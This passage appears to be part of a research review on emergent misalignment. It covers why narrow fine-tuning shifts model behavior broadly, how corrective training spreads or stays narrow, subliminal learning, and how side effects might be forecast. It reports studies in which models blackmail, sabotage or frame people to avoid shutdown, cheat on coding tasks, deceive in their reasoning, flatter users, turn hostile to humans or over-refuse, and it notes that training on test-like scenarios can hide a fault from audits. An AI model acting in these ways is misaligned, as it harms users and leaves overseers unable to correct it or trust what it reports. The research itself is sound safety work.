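This measure is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have turned back. It spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't coincide with the change in behavior, and the later phases had no comparable spike. The path wavered throughout, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

These results show that this signature is unreliable, at least in one model trained mainly on one dataset. They are only weak evidence against shared representations in general. The strongest evidence for shared representations comes from removing persona directions from activations or penalizing certain latents during training, and Rao and colleagues tested neither. A shared cause also doesn't require a sudden turn in the weights, since training could strengthen an existing persona gradually.

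### Loss of general capability

Fine-tuning can erase knowledge a model had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that has lost its knowledge of how electricity works may give dangerous advice without malicious intent. Hao and Andrews found such a case in a model trained on customer-support conversations, which told a user it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet.

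Capability loss is a good explanation for some factual errors and bad advice. It may also have inflated the results for Ministral, which changed most in EMERGE and lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, math and instruction following. Ministral also shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, far more than any other control. But Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability and shifted only moderately overall, while Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest shift and lost just 1.7 points.

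Domingues and colleagues tested the forgetting explanation most carefully for hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, where a wrong answer could reflect ignorance. Models trained on harmful data shifted by 0.261 on average and lost 1.4 points of capability, while their controls shifted by −0.023 and gained 0.1 points. The 1.5-point difference in capability is too small to explain the gap in behavior, especially since capability change and behavioral shift were only weakly correlated, at −0.27 or closer to zero for each behavior. Forgetting also doesn't explain why a model would become hostile to humans. It is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though Gupta and colleagues are right that the field needs broader capability tests.

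### Erosion of earlier safety training

Fine-tuning might instead undo the training that made the model well-behaved. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the base model of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the chat model built from it, and the chat model after training on insecure code. Each processed an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The chat model gave the harmful words a low probability, while the other two gave them similar, much higher probabilities. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code lets old behavior return instead of teaching new behavior.

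Giordani also subtracted the base model's average activation on insecure code from the chat model's and treated the difference as an alignment direction. In early layers, the insecure-code model's activations were about as far along this direction as the chat model's. In later layers, they moved back toward the base model's.

However, a projection onto one direction can't show that a model has returned to its starting point. If the base model is at (0, 0) and the chat model is at (10, 0), the alignment direction is the horizontal axis. A fine-tuned model at (5, 20) has moved halfway back along that axis, but it is farther from the base model than the chat model is. The measurement also used insecure code, which the model had been trained to write, so some change was likely whether or not its behavior changed elsewhere.

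Giordani compared gradients from the insecure-code dataset and its educational version, and found that they were often perpendicular or opposed. Nadaf found that the two versions push a model toward malicious answers almost equally. These results may be compatible, because Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before comparing. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. If Giordani took the mean over both datasets, the comparison shows that intent makes some difference but hides how much the two datasets have in common.

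Erosion of safety training explains some of the evidence well. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal, and a few hundred good examples can restore a misaligned model, as we would expect if its good behavior had weakened but not disappeared. OpenAI also found that misaligned models lose activity in their helpful-assistant latents, which fits this explanation. But erosion can only return a model to its earlier state, and fine-tuning on bad health advice made a version of GPT-4o without safety training far more misaligned than before. The insecure-code model also kept refusing most harmful requests, which is odd if its safety training had eroded.

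The erosion explanation also relies on shared representations. To explain why training on code affects ordinary conversation, Giordani compared the main differences between the chat and base models on insecure code and on toxic text. The largest difference on toxic text closely matched the second-largest on insecure code. Giordani interprets this match as a shared direction that suppresses both, so weakening it through code would also weaken it in conversation. The disagreement is about whether training mainly weakens a good shared variable or strengthens a bad one, and both could happen in the same model.

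### Collapse of the ability to keep characters apart

The persona account assumes that fine-tuning changes which character a model plays but not how well it can play characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, from May 2026, proposes that harmful training also damages this ability. In its experiments, models played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 items about morality from 0 to 5. Each character rated every item ten times.

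After training on insecure code, the models' answers became more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. The same character also gave less consistent answers to the same question. Across four model families, a measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure code and by 60% after secure code. Most of the instability therefore comes with fine-tuning on code in general, although insecure code caused more of it in every family.

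The researchers ruled out two simple explanations: a general loss of knowledge and a lost ability to follow the questionnaire's instructions. None of the four model families showed a statistically detectable loss on a broad knowledge test after insecure-code training. GPT-4o also answered correctly all 300 times on a task that required looking up a number in a table and replying in the same format as the questionnaire.

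"Collapse" may be too strong a word, though, because the spread between characters grew by 70% on average after insecure-code training. If the characters were merging, their average answers should have become more alike. The models' portrayals seem to have become cruder but remained distinct.

The evidence from inside the model is modest. The researchers recorded activations for 1,000 character descriptions in Qwen3-235B and computed the same participation ratio that Domingues and colleagues used. At the last layer, the characters varied along 10.5% fewer effective dimensions after insecure-code training than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure-code training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two was only half a percentage point. Each result comes from a single training run.

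This account explains the extreme and unstable answers better than a complete switch to a villainous persona does. It also fits the scores for care and fairness, which fell when the researchers told the original models to play toxic characters but stayed high in most models trained on insecure code when they answered as themselves. Those fine-tuned models rated nearly everything highly.

Collapse doesn't explain why damaging a model's ability to play characters would make it malicious instead of merely erratic. Adding a persona direction to a Qwen model, without any training that could have damaged this ability, produced malicious but coherent answers. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model is compatible with some collapse, and the researchers who proposed collapse say that the two can occur together. They suggest training a model on harmful data while penalizing any change in how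 it answers as other characters. If the assistant still became malicious, persona selection could explain the change without collapse.

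## What happens when the narrow training is a correction?

In most experiments so far, researchers trained models on deliberately bad data, but developers usually fine-tune a model to improve it. Researchers have seen some corrections improve behavior on other topics too, some make something else worse, and some work only on prompts like those in the training data.

### Undoing emergent misalignment

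The quickest helpful side effects appear in models that researchers had misaligned on purpose. Training on secure code can undo the misalignment that insecure code causes in GPT-4o, but the corrective data doesn't have to be about code. Wang and colleagues found that 35 steps of training on correct health advice lowered the misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.5%, nearly as low as the 0.1% after secure code.

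However, the model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original field reverses the earlier fine-tuning, while training in another field mainly suppresses its spread to other behaviors.

The two-feature regression from the discussion of narrow and broad changes gives the same result. In that example, training on bad medical advice left a weight of 0.4 on a general feature of strength 2 and 0.2 on a medical feature of strength 1. The table shows the effect of then training the model by gradient descent to stop giving bad advice. This calculation is not from Wang and colleagues.

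| Correction | General weight | Medical weight | Bad advice on medical prompts | Bad advice on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Good medical answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good answers on other topics | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Training on good medical answers lowers both weights because those answers activate both features. Training on good answers about other topics leaves the medical weight unchanged because those answers activate only the general feature. A developer who tested the model trained on other topics only with general questions would think the repair was complete.

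The repaired GPT-4o models may also have some undetected misalignment, despite scoring near zero. The score comes from 44 questions that were not designed to resemble coding requests. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment on prompts that did resemble them, even though ordinary chat data had seemed to prevent it. On a wider set of tests, every misaligned behavior declined during the repair, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps.

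Re-alignment may also be an unusually easy correction, because the model had been well behaved until shortly before and training only had to restore an existing persona. How quickly it works can depend on incidental properties of the data, as Rao and colleagues found when they matched the lengths of safe and risky answers.

### Rewarding good behavior in one field

A harder test is to improve a model that nobody has sabotaged. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers reported such a test in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate realistic conversations that test these traits in 12 fields. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease can't find a study that the assistant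 cited earlier, and a good answer retracts the claim.

The team trained two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power. One received only standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, the team replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations. The second copy did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or other OpenAI teams had built independently, by 9.1 percentage points on average. There were statistically significant improvements on 30 tests and significant declines on three.

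Those conversations covered many fields, so the team trained another copy with trait conversations about health only. The table compares it with the standard copy on tests unrelated to health, where a higher score is better.

| Test | Standard training | With health-only trait data |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
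| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment questions | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Overall, the health-only model did better on 17 of 19 tests. Training good conduct in one field improved conduct in others, which is nearly the reverse of what happened in the bad-medical-advice experiments.

To check whether the rewards or the conversations caused the improvement, the team also trained a copy on the same multi-field conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This copy showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the copy rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The topic of the training data therefore matters less than which answers the training favors. However, the control used conversations from many fields, so it doesn't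 separate the effect of the rewards from that of the conversations in the health-only model.

The same training also made the model refuse more often, a less welcome side effect. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. Some of the extra refusals on the tests were appropriate, and refusing more doesn't account for most of the gains. On prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

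The paper offers only modest evidence for a single internal variable for good character that the training could have raised. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.107. The main axis of variation explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15% to 21% by chance. In the EMERGE benchmark, where all the models had undergone harmful fine-tuning, the main axis explained 77.5%. The two analyses used different tests and models, so the gap may mean little. It could also mean that harmful fine-tuning shifts many behaviors together, while ordinary differences between models have many separate causes.

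The trait training also changed how the model responded to personas. A prompt describing a bad medical adviser lowered the average score on health tests by 0.251 for the standard model but only 0.119 for the trait-trained model. A prompt describing a careful adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the training didn't simply make the model ignore persona prompts.

When the trait-trained model was later fine-tuned on bad medical advice, its score on the general misalignment questions fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the model before reinforcement learning. This resistance is harder to interpret, because a long run of any reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

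### Advice about other people's dilemmas

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares a correction aimed directly at a fault with one aimed at the reasoning behind it. The Anthropic researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it acts as an agent, taking actions with software tools. The scenarios tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, often to avoid being shut down. The original model misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

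Researchers first trained the model on scenarios much like the tests, keeping only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. To improve those transcripts, they then told the model to think carefully about ethics and openness as it wrote them, and removed this instruction before training. Finally, they trained it on ordinary conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma.

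| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size, even though the assistant in it never faces the dilemma itself and never uses a tool. The advice-trained model also showed the least misaligned behavior overall in a separate automated audit. Training on the test-like scenarios lowered the misalignment score on the test but didn't reduce misalignment on the held-out audits. This is risky because the developer loses a warning sign while the underlying problem remains.

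The released models followed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. The variety of situations it covered can't be the whole explanation. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why). When they skipped that step, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the users' dilemmas were of the same kind.

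Another, simpler explanation for the weak result from the first dataset is that Claude had written those answers without special instructions, so training on them mostly repeated what the model already did 78% of the time and, by Ren's analysis, had little influence. The rewritten answers differed more from the model's usual ones, so training on them could change it more. This probably accounts for part of the difference between datasets, but it doesn't explain why training on the advice carried over to the audits and training on the large test-like dataset didn't.

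The persona account suggests a reason. In one of the tests, the model misbehaved more when the story's AI had a name other than Claude. This suggests that earlier safety training had attached good behavior to the Claude character, and that the model partly left that character when the prompt read like fiction. To change what the model expects of AI characters in general, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, then on ordinary chat. Few of the documents resembled the tests, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

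After this kind of training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so a model can evidently learn a description of a good character without fully adopting it.

### Corrections that stay narrow

Anthropic's later experience suggests that this kind of success is not typical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Although this is a judgment by people who work on production models rather than a measured rate, it covers more attempts than any single experiment.

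Competing training may be one cause. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models misbehave mainly because reinforcement learning rewards apparent success on hard-to-grade tasks, and that character training hasn't overcome this in practice. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. A correction could move a shared variable in the right direction and still have little lasting effect if a much larger training run keeps moving it back.

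Other corrections do carry over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in audits with longer conversations, while largely preserving general ability. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results show that a correction for deception can reduce deception in new settings, but not that it improves unrelated behavior. The agents could also try many methods and keep the best, so the results are weak evidence of how an average correction turns out.

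### Warmer answers and more errors

Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to give warmer answers. On tests of factual knowledge, medical advice and resistance to conspiracy theories, the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness.

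The warm models kept their scores on standard benchmarks, so a loss of knowledge or general ability doesn't explain their errors. Models trained to sound cold didn't show a similar rise in errors, so fine-tuning on conversations wasn't enough to cause it. Warmth training seems to affect whether a model tells a user something unwelcome more than whether it knows the answer.

A persona can explain this result. People comforting someone often avoid contradicting them, so a model that has learned to represent warm speakers may also have learned that they let mistakes pass. But a persona could also have explained the opposite result, since a warm speaker might be conscientious and take extra care over medical facts because the user's health is at stake. Unless researchers measure which traits go with warmth inside the model, they can give this explanation only after seeing the result.

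Ordinary data can also strengthen a fault the model already has. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on benign human-written text made the version of GPT-4o without safety training more likely to suggest suicide unprompted. Standard GPT-4o also became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned answers after 5 to 10 steps on such text. The incoherence suggests that the training partly disrupted the model in general, so these are weaker examples of harmful spread than the warmth result. Over-refusal after safety training is a more familiar case, and the variable behind that side effect is easier to identify.

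### Traits that survive filtering

Developers can also try to correct a model by removing bad examples from its training data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a research update from June 2026, examines why this often works poorly. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The training data was broad rather than narrow, but the results are relevant to what a correction has to contain.

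The team studied three faults in Gemini 3 Flash, a Google chat model. It expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. They fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. In one version, the answers came from a larger Gemini model. In others, they came from Olmo's original data or from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

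Blackmail and doubts about the date persisted when the answers came from Gemini, but not when answers to the same prompts came from the other sources. To find the prompts responsible for the date confusion, the team picked out 734 for which either the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

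A small calculation, not from the update, shows how this can happen. Suppose date confusion is the sum of a general weight, which reflects how much the model behaves like Gemini on every prompt, and a date weight, which applies only to prompts about dates. Matching Gemini's answers requires a total of 1, and matching Olmo's requires 0.

| Answers to date prompts | Answers to other prompts | General weight | Date weight | Date confusion |
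|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Olmo | Gemini | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gemini | Olmo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deleted | Olmo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the date prompts removes what held the date weight at −1, so the general weight determines the model's behavior. Olmo's answers provide examples of a model behaving differently. All five rows match the experimental results in direction.

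The calculation treats "being like Gemini" as one variable, but Google DeepMind found evidence against that. Distress depended much less on which model had written the answers, and it fell when the prompts changed, whichever model was the teacher. Blackmail also behaved differently from date confusion. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts involving refusals, under 1% of the data, increased it. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, a tendency that many kinds of examples can teach.

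The filter may have failed because the automated rater that chose the prompts missed mild examples of the faults, which then taught the stronger forms. The team can't yet distinguish this from an effect of persona. Ability may also explain part of the blackmail result, because the Olmo model itself almost never noticed an opportunity to blackmail anyone. But among the models that did notice, the one trained on Olmo's data was the least likely to take the opportunity.

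### What the theory must add

The earlier formula for a single shared variable can describe all of these outcomes if the size of the shift is allowed to depend on the prompt, q:

$$\Delta_b(q) \approx w_b \, s(q)$$

s(q) is the shift when the model processes q, and w has the same meaning as before. If s is large on other topics, the correction spreads, helpfully if w has the right sign and harmfully if it has the wrong one. The correction stays narrow if s is close to zero away from the training prompts. The formula can fit any result if researchers choose w and s after seeing it. For most of the corrections here, nobody had measured either one beforehand, so shared representations are consistent with all three outcomes but don't yet explain why each one occurred.

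The theory can predict the size of s only if it specifies what the training answers have in common beyond their topic and how much they differ from what the model would have written anyway. The controls in the OpenAI and Anthropic experiments suggest that both matter. Training on the same conversations had different effects with different rewards, and training on the same kind of dilemma had different effects depending on how Claude wrote the answer. Similarity between training and test prompts is a poor predictor, since the training data that most closely matched the tests in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments carried over worst to the audits.

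The theory must also predict where the shift stops. A model can learn to behave well everywhere or only when a prompt resembles the correction, and both may fit the training data. The filtering results suggest that counterexamples matter more than the absence of bad examples. Counterexamples can also narrow a correction, as when ordinary chat teaches a model to limit its bad behavior to coding requests. Their effect therefore depends on whether they cover the contexts where the fault could remain.

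Before training, researchers could most readily measure the signs of w. For example, they could steer the original model toward warmth and count its factual errors. The results wouldn't be conclusive, since steering and fine-tuning can have different effects, but researchers could then use the persona explanation to make a falsifiable prediction.

Even these measurements would apply only to a particular starting model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then applied alignment fine-tuning. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning. A theory based on the fine-tuning data alone would predict the same outcome for both models. The effect of a correction therefore depends on what the model already associates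 with the corrected behavior.

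## Are side effects unpredictable in principle, or only with current tools?

Nobody predicted that training on insecure code would make a model praise dictators. Whether better tools could have warned the researchers depends on what "unpredictable" means. The word can stand for at least five claims:

1. The data, the starting weights and the training procedure don't determine the outcome.
2. They do determine it, but nobody can learn the outcome more cheaply than by training a copy and testing it.
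3. The outcome depends on tiny differences, such as the random seed.
4. No finite set of tests covers every behavior that might change.
5. The changes inside the model don't match human concepts, so people can't say in advance what to expect.

### What training a copy can settle

The starting weights, data and training procedure together determine the outcome of fine-tuning. Repeating a run with the same random numbers produces the same final weights, apart from tiny rounding differences when processors add numbers in a different order. Chat models choose their words partly at random, but the weights fix the probabilities.

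A developer can find out how a fine-tuned model will answer a given question by training a copy and asking it. If the developer then releases that same copy, its answer to that question is already known. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but that result doesn't apply to a training run with a fixed number of steps, which always stops.

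For narrow fine-tuning, training a copy also takes fairly little compute. Schreiber and Goldstein needed only 43 training steps for each insecure-code run. Testing took more work, since they scored over a million responses across their models. Such testing can't show how a copy would answer questions that nobody asks it.

### Data with no visible sign of the trait

Side effects depend so much on the starting weights that the data alone can be useless for predicting them. Cloud and colleagues reported the clearest example, subliminal learning, in 2025. Lists of numbers passed a preference for owls from one model to another. The researchers had filtered out explicit references to owls, so a person checking the data would have found nothing wrong.

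They also proved a theorem about it, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The theorem covers a teacher (the model that writes the data) and a student that start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights.

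A simple case shows why. Let v be the small weight change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how much each output on the number prompts changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J v$$

and the dot product with the teacher's change is

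$$v \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert Jv \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so this step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the prompts are about. It moves the student toward the trait whenever the trait changed the teacher's outputs on those prompts.

The guarantee disappears if the student starts from different weights. As an invented example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and b controls how much it favors owls. Its output on number prompts is a + 0.1b, so raising the teacher's b by 1 raises that output by 0.1. A student with the same formula matches the new output by raising a, and raising b a tenth as much, so it ends up favoring owls slightly more. A student whose output is a − 0.1b makes up the same difference by raising a and lowering b, so it ends up favoring owls less. Because the data is identical in both cases, nobody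 could predict both results from the data alone, but someone who also had the weights could compute J and predict each one.

The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. One copy, the teacher, learned to classify the digits. Another copy, the student, had the same starting weights but learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

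During this training, the gradient for matching the extra outputs and the gradient for recognizing digits had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each step that helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A tiny but persistent alignment between gradients can cause a large side effect, and researchers with access to the weights can measure and remove it. However, they have to know which side effect to look for, because the calculation needs a gradient for digit recognition.

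Shared starting weights help a great deal but are not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many teacher-student pairs of small Pythia-160M models, varying what the two had in common. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and the typical size of the increase when it did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
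|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

In a second model family, OLMo, the typical increase was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 points for different ones. Some of the information in the numbers must therefore affect separately trained models in similar ways.

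The data may also contain more traces of the preference than it appears to. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists still transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal, and argues that only a student with matching weights can recover the trait. The Pythia results make that too strong as a general rule. But a person who noticed that some number was unusually common still couldn't tell from this that the teacher liked bears.

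Side effects also depend on training settings. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, and varied the LoRA rank, which sets the size of the added matrices. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512 afterward. The rank 32 figure fell to 12.9% without the system prompt used in training. The effect also vanished when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia when training all the weights, so "artifact" is probably too strong, but the effect is clearly fragile.

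### Forecasts that cost less than training

Training a copy is less practical when a developer wants to compare hundreds of datasets or each run is long. Three results suggest that forecasts that need less compute are possible, although each concerns a narrower question than what side effects a dataset will have.

| Measurement | What it needs | What it forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training step | Original model, training data, paired good and bad answers | Which groups of questions will shift most | Correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 |
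| Activations before fine-tuning | Original model, and some test scores from the fine-tuned one | Scores on other questions | 20% to 50% of variance explained |
| Toxic persona latent | Fine-tuned model | Misalignment that sampled answers don't show | Increase when 5% of the data is bad |

Nadaf's measurement of the first step is the closest to a true forecast, because it requires no further training. A correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 means it explains about 60% of the variation between groups of questions. The relationship was nearly the same after 20 steps as after 375, so the forecast didn't get worse as training went on.

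But much of this correlation reflects how easily each question's answers shift under any training. The measurement is also a poor way to screen datasets, since a developer relying on it would have suspected ordinary chat more than insecure code. The first training step on insecure code pointed toward malicious answers five to seven times more than the complete weight changes of three published misaligned models did.

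In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues recorded the original model's activations on each test question and measured how far they extended along 150 random directions. A regression on these measurements explained 20% to 50% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's scores on questions not used to fit it. Fitting the regression requires scores from the fine-tuned model, so this method could reduce testing but not avoid the training. It also predicts the score after fine-tuning rather than the change in score, so part of its success may come from questions on which the original model would also score poorly. The original activations can't fully explain the scores, because models trained on different datasets scored differently on the same questions.

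Before fine-tuning, the researchers in the same study also measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts. The greater this overlap, the more closely the prompt's later shift resembled the shift on the training data. At a middle layer, the overlap explained 84% of the variation in resemblance, compared with 3% for random directions, but at the last layer it explained only 26%. This result is more promising because it predicts where a shift will reach, which the formula for a single shared variable doesn't, although it doesn't predict whether the shift will be harmful.

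The toxic persona latent (#10) is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared only once 75% of the code or 25% of the health advice was bad, but the latent was already noticeably more active at 5%. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% for misalignment on the main test but had become more deceptive on other tests.

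The increase at 5% is a useful warning if more bad data is still to come, because it gives the developer time to stop. If the dataset is final and the model never misbehaves, the increase is a false alarm. The cheating model is better evidence, because there the latent pointed to a fault that the main test had missed.

Forecasts that use directions from the original model also depend on those directions still working after fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. Researchers found an honesty direction in Llama-3.3-70B and then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model along the old direction lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another. On a separate honesty test, the steered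 model did better than the original model. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning did not rotate the direction, but the steering results can't establish this, because a direction could rotate by 30 degrees and still have most of its effect. A direction that still mostly works may be enough for forecasting, though.

The filter based on feature distances removed much of the harm from a mixed code dataset, which is also evidence that measurements on the original model can identify damaging data. But forecasting side effects takes more than adding up a separate effect for each example, because an example's effect depends on the rest of the dataset. When Clarke and colleagues diluted poisoned data with clean examples, the poisoned data had a stronger effect.

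### How many measurements each mechanism requires

If side effects come from incidental overlap, a forecaster might have to check all 2.2 trillion pairs of latents in GPT-4o's SAE. Computing the overlaps is the easy part of the forecast. If each direction has 5,120 entries, as in Qwen2.5-14B, computing every cosine takes about 11 quadrillion multiplications, which a single data-center GPU could do in a few minutes. If the forecaster already knows which 100 latents the training will move, only about 210 million pairs need checking. These estimates are not from any of the studies.

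Finding out what each overlap does to behavior takes much more work. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 latents by steering, less than 0.05% of the total. Testing the rest this way would take about 2,100 times as much work, and even then the effects of many small changes might not simply add together. So incidental overlap would make side effects very laborious to predict with present methods, but it gives no reason to think that prediction is impossible.

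If side effects share a common cause, predicting them takes far fewer measurements. The EMERGE benchmark has 13 datasets and eight behaviors, so without shared structure a forecaster has to measure 104 separate effects for each model. If one variable accounts for all of them, the forecaster only needs to know how far each dataset moves that variable and how strongly each behavior depends on it, which is 21 numbers. Three shared variables require 63 numbers, and five require 105, one more than measuring every effect separately.

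One result from Haseeb and Tahir looks like a successful forecast of this kind. They measured how much fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones on ten held-out pairs. The average rise was 0.290 after medical training, 0.296 after financial training and 0.290 after sports training. Someone who had measured only the medical model could have predicted the other two almost exactly.

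The match is weaker when the models write their own answers. On 168 prompts outside the training topics, 26.8% of the medical model's answers were misaligned, compared with 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sports model. All ten pairs also came from the medical model, and the other two might not write such answers. Still, testing one of these models would have given a developer a rough idea of the other two, and there would be no reason to expect that if the overlap were incidental.

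### How much the random seed matters

A random seed sets details of a training run such as the order of the examples and the initial values of the LoRA matrices. If changing the seed could turn a harmless result into a harmful one, a forecast based only on the data and the starting weights would often be wrong.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of their 12 open models with two seeds. The table shows the five models in which at least one run had a statistically significant effect. Each number is how much further alignment fell after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, on a scale from 0 to 10. Asterisks mark significant differences.

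| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein count the last three models as inconsistent because only one of each model's two runs showed a statistically significant effect. But in each of the five models, both runs moved in the same direction. The seed seems to have changed the size of the effect, sometimes by a factor of two or three, but not whether it occurred. Two runs per model are too few to conclude much more.

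The timing of misalignment also varied. It usually appeared late in these runs, when the models had already learned most of the coding task, so stopping early could prevent it. With one seed, Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24 of 40. With the other, the last safe checkpoint was step 12, when it had learned only 75% of the task. A developer who chose a stopping point from the first run would have stopped the second too late.

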